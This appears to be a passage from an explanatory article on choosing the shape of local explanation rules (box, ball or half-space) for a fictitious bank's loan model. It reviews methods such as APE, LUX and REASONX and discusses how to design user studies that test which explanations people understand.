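The bank fills in the last column by changing one feature at a time and repeatedly halving the interval in which the decision changes. It takes about ten queries per feature to locate the limit to within 100. Age and the two lengths of time don't affect the decision here, so there should be a good reason to include them in a rule. Explanation software can easily include such a feature anyway. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) ran Anchors on a loan model that converts exactly into rules, and got a condition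 on the loan amount that was not in the model's own rules.

Changing one feature at a time doesn't show whether the boundary is slanted, so the bank raises the applicant's income by 5,000 and searches for the debt limit again. The limit rises from 16,000 to 21,000, and the limit on the requested loan also rises by 5,000. A box would have fit well if the debt limit had stayed at 16,000. The increases suggest that the model refuses anyone whose debt and requested loan add up to more than a year's income, which is indeed how it works. It refuses half of all applicants.

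A real bank would know only the model's answers to its queries. Günther and colleagues prove that common local explanations aren't informative unless one assumes the model is fairly simple or robust, so the bank should repeat the probe starting from several other applicants before it relies on the pattern.

The next table gives three rules, one of each shape, all with a fidelity of 95%. The ball is centred on the applicant, and distance is measured after scaling the features so that their full ranges are equally long.

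| Rule | Conditions | Numbers stated | Features named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| Ball | 1 | 12 | 6 | 0.03% |
| Half-space | 1 | 1 | 3 | 53% |

In a letter to the applicant, they would read as follows:

- **Box:** "We refuse 95% of applicants who earn less than 39,000 and owe more than 11,000."
- **Ball:** "We refuse 95% of applicants who are close to you. To check whether someone is close, divide the difference in income by 19,600, in debt and in loan by 9,800, in age by 9.8, and in years at the job and at the address by 3.9. Square the six results and add them up. The total must be at most 1."
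- **Half-space:** "We refuse 95% of applicants whose debt and requested loan add up to more than 95% of their yearly income."

The ball is unsuitable here, even though moving its centre would greatly raise its coverage. A ball centred on someone of average age and job history with no income, a debt of 50,000 and a request for another 50,000 can include this applicant, cover about 15% of all applicants and make no errors. But the applicant would still have to check six features, and the rule would describe the applicant by their closeness to somebody very different.

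The box is the easiest to check, and a third condition, on the requested loan, would raise its coverage to only 32%. But the box would mislead this applicant, whose easiest way to get a loan is to ask for less. The bank would approve a loan of 6,000, which is among the 5% of cases where the box is wrong. Someone who earns 36,000 and owes 30,000 is in the box whatever loan they ask for, so the applicant would conclude from the letter that asking for less won't help.

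*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives a loan example in which a guaranteed rule needs six conditions, while a rule with two conditions has an error rate of 2%. The shorter rule suits someone who only wants to know why the bank approved the loan. But the average error rate is a poor guide for someone who plans to change something, because the rule may be wrong in the very situation the change would create.

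For this applicant, an error-free box has to limit income to 36,000 and require more than 18,000 each of debt and requested loan, and it covers 15% of applicants. The half-space becomes error-free if the bank replaces "95% of their yearly income" with "their yearly income", and its coverage drops only from 53% to 50%. The half-space covers more applicants because a low value on one feature can make up for a high value on another. Someone who earns 36,000, owes 5,000 and asks for 45,000 is outside both boxes, but their debt and requested loan total 50,000, which still explains the refusal. Koriche and colleagues also argue that a weighted sum generally describes at least as many inputs as a rule that fixes the same features one by one.

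The bank should therefore choose the half-space. Its three features are all amounts of money, and the only arithmetic is one addition. In the final letter, the bank could write, "We refuse applicants whose debt and requested loan add up to more than their yearly income. Yours add up to 50,000, and you earn 36,000. With your present income and debt, we would lend you up to 6,000." The last sentence is a claim about approvals, which testing the refusal rule doesn't cover, so the bank has to check it separately.

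The box could easily be the better choice for a different model. If the sum also included age and years in the job, two plain limits would probably be more useful despite their lower coverage. A bank that uses the same sum for everyone can also avoid the choice by defining a new feature, total debt after the loan as a share of income, which turns the half-space into a box with one condition.

### Methods that let the data choose

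Probing by hand is practical for one letter but not for thousands. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, describes a method called APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations) that tests the boundary near each case and picks the type of explanation accordingly:

1. Generate inputs around the case, and shrink or enlarge the area until it just reaches inputs with another label. The closest of these is the nearest counterfactual.
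2. Draw new inputs around that counterfactual, from an area large enough to include the case.
3. Test whether the inputs with the case's label form a single cluster, and whether the others do too.
4. Test whether the two labels separate cleanly, by checking that each input's nearest neighbour has the same label.
5. If both tests succeed, fit a weighted sum and extend its area for as long as its accuracy holds up. Otherwise, return an Anchors rule or a small decision tree, with one counterfactual for each cluster of inputs with the other label.

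Unlike LIME's weighted sum, this one comes with a stated area where it applies, so the result is essentially a half-space limited to points within a certain distance of the counterfactual.

On *Titanic* data, APE explained the prediction for a 42-year-old woman in first class with three children using a weighted sum in which sex had by far the largest weight. For a 25-year-old man in second class, the tests failed, so APE returned the rule "if male with no children, then died". It also gave counterfactuals showing that the model would have predicted survival if he had been a woman or had had two children.

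Delaunay tested APE on 12 tabular datasets with five types of model, using 100 cases for each combination. Weighted sums were on average 12 percentage points more accurate where the tests had indicated that they were suitable than where they hadn't. Explanations chosen case by case were 21 points more accurate than those produced by always using LIME or a similar method that samples at the boundary. The 21-point difference somewhat overstates APE's advantage, because Delaunay scored each explanation in the area used to train it and didn't match the explanations for coverage.

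The tests also reject some accurate weighted sums. For a neural network trained on mortality data, they rejected every case even though the sums averaged 100% accuracy. The fourth step is very strict if applied literally, because two inputs on either side of a flat boundary can be each other's nearest neighbours. APE tests only whether a weighted sum fits, so a failure doesn't mean that a box will do better.

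The results show that one shape rarely suits a whole dataset. The tests rejected weighted sums for 65% of cases in census data with one model and 25% with another, and for nearly all cases in a blood-donation dataset.

**Slanted conditions inside a rule.** APE chooses between a sum and a rule, but a rule can also contain sums. Bobek and Nalepa (2023) point out in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* that LORE, Anchors and the similar method EXPLAN produce overcomplicated rules when the model's boundary is a slanted line, because they have to approximate it with steps. LUX grows a decision tree from real cases near the one to explain, with few artificial ones. At each split, it finds the best limit on a single feature and fits a slanted line to the two features that influence the model most, then uses whichever separates the labels better.

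A typical rule from LUX has one slanted and one ordinary condition, such as "x₂ below x₁ + 12.36, and x₂ at least 7.92". The region is a polytope, but each condition involves at most two features, so software can draw each one as a line on a flat chart. The fictitious bank's boundary involves three features, so LUX would have to approximate it with several slanted lines unless the bank first combined debt and requested loan into one feature.

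Bobek and Nalepa compared the four methods on 57 datasets and ranked them on each. In the table, 4 is the best possible average rank and 1 the worst.

| | LUX | Anchors | LORE | EXPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features in the rule | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Fidelity | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coverage | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

LUX had the shortest rules and the highest fidelity, with about the same coverage as Anchors and LORE. These results are based on ranks, which don't show how large the differences were, and a method got the lowest score whenever it returned no explanation. Measuring rule length by features is fairer to boxes than measuring it by conditions, because a slanted condition then counts as two, but it still ignores the arithmetic needed to check a slanted condition.

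**Adding the user's own conditions.** *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) takes a decision tree that imitates the model and turns each of its paths into a set of linear conditions. Users can add their own conditions, for instance that age must stay the same, and ask what follows. In one example, water is liquid if the room's temperature plus the heat from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Adding the condition that the room is at −10 degrees gives a simple range for the heater, which must add between 10 and 110 degrees. The same step turned the bank's half-space into a maximum loan of 6,000. REASONX lets a bank keep a slanted rule internally and send each applicant a simple limit, though it doesn't choose the shape itself.

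State and colleagues compared its rules with those of Anchors on 100 cases from the census data, with a minimum fidelity of 95% for both.

| Method | Average conditions | Fidelity | Coverage | Cases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 2.7 | 93.0% | 17% | 100% |
| REASONX, tree of depth 3 | 3.0 | 97.9% | 69% | 70% |
| REASONX, tree of depth 5 | 4.0 | 98.8% | 60% | 76% |

REASONX's rules seem to have four times the coverage of Anchors' rules, with only a fraction of a condition more on average. But REASONX's averages leave out the 30% of cases for which it had no rule, and these may well be the hardest. A fair comparison would score Anchors on the 70 cases for which REASONX had a rule.

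The results on credit data also support fitting the explanation near the case. On German credit data, a tree fitted to the whole model agreed with it on 77% of cases, and its rules averaged 2.9 conditions. Trees fitted around individual cases agreed with the model 95% of the time in those neighbourhoods, and their rules averaged 2.0 conditions. The local rules were shorter on all five datasets, although on one of them the local trees had lower fidelity than the whole-model tree. State and colleagues haven't yet tested REASONX on users.

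### Testing the choice on people

None of these methods measures what a reader can do with the result. The fictitious bank chose a half-space because it seemed easy enough for its applicants, and an experiment could test whether it is.

Both groups should see rules for the same model and the same applicants, in the same layout and with equal fidelity and coverage. The error-free box from the example covers 15% of applicants, as does the error-free half-space "debt and requested loan exceed income by more than 39,000". Matching removes the half-space's main advantage, its coverage. The matched half-space also excludes the applicant in the example, whose debt and requested loan exceed income by only 14,000. A second comparison, with each rule at its best, would show what readers gain in practice.

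Each participant would then do a simulation task, with "the rule doesn't tell" as a possible answer, and a counterfactual task, such as deciding whether the rule would still guarantee a refusal if the requested loan fell by 10,000. Participants would rate how much they liked the rule only after finishing both tasks, and the ratings would not count towards the score.

**How many people.** Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 70% to 80% correct. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group, if each gives one answer, is

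n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The first bracket combines the significance level with the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The second measures how much individual answers vary. Smaller differences require larger groups, about 1,250 people each to detect a rise from 70% to 75%. Comparing all three shapes takes about 390 people per group for the ten-point difference, because three comparisons require a stricter significance level.

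Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but less than proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.2, so researchers need about 930 answers per group, or 78 people. Doubling the questions to 24 reduces this to 68 people, and no number of questions can bring it below 58.

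If everyone answers six questions with each shape, about 39 people in total might be enough, because each person serves as their own comparison. This assumes that the benefit of a shape is the same for everyone and that practice with one shape doesn't affect the other. Half the participants should start with each shape, and recruiting more than 39 would be wise.

In Bobek and Nalepa's own user test of LUX, twelve participants saw explanations with charts and seven saw them as text only. The two groups had similar scores and times, but they were so small that the test could have missed even a large difference.

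### Changing two things at once

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, show that the effect of an explanation's format can easily be mistaken for the effect of its content. They explained a cancer-risk calculator to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students using two methods. The SHAP explanation was always a chart. The other method, Occlusion-1, is simpler and gives the change in predicted risk if one feature took a healthy person's value. Half of each group saw the Occlusion-1 explanation as a chart and half saw it as text.

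Participants rated their understanding on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for Occlusion-1 than for SHAP.

| Comparison with the SHAP chart | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1, both formats together | 0.45 (p = 0.001) | 0.58 (p = 0.004) |
| Occlusion-1 as a chart | 0.04 (p = 0.847) | 0.51 (p = 0.088) |
| Occlusion-1 as text | 0.80 (p = 0.001) | 0.67 (p = 0.008) |

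In the top row, the public understood the simpler method better because it was presented as text. The advantage disappeared when both explanations were charts. The students' results are less clear, because the simpler method's advantage as a chart was almost as large as its advantage as text, but not statistically significant. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of format and content, because Rago and colleagues didn't test SHAP as text. They saw no way to put it into words that was both accurate and readable.

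Comparisons of shapes can also mix up the effects of shape and presentation. Boxes are easy to write as sentences and half-spaces are easy to draw, so researchers may show boxes as text and half-spaces as drawings. If readers prefer the half-spaces, the researchers can't tell whether the shape or the drawing is the reason. To separate the two effects, they have to show each shape in both forms, which doubles the number of groups.

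Another common error is to score only how much people like an explanation. In the same experiment, Rago and colleagues also asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Depending on the group and the method, the typical participant had a 24% to 39% chance of being right, compared with 25% for guessing. There was no reliable difference between the methods, though the task may have been too hard to reveal one. Average ratings of understanding still ranged from 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10, so the ratings weren't evidence that people knew what the percentages meant.

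Easy cases can also hide a difference between shapes. Anyone can guess, without relying on the rule they read, that the bank will refuse an applicant who earns 10,000, owes 45,000 and asks for another 45,000. If most questions are like this, every group scores close to 100%. Researchers can avoid this by grouping applicants into bands before the experiment, based on their distance from the edge of each rule, and drawing the same number at random from each band.
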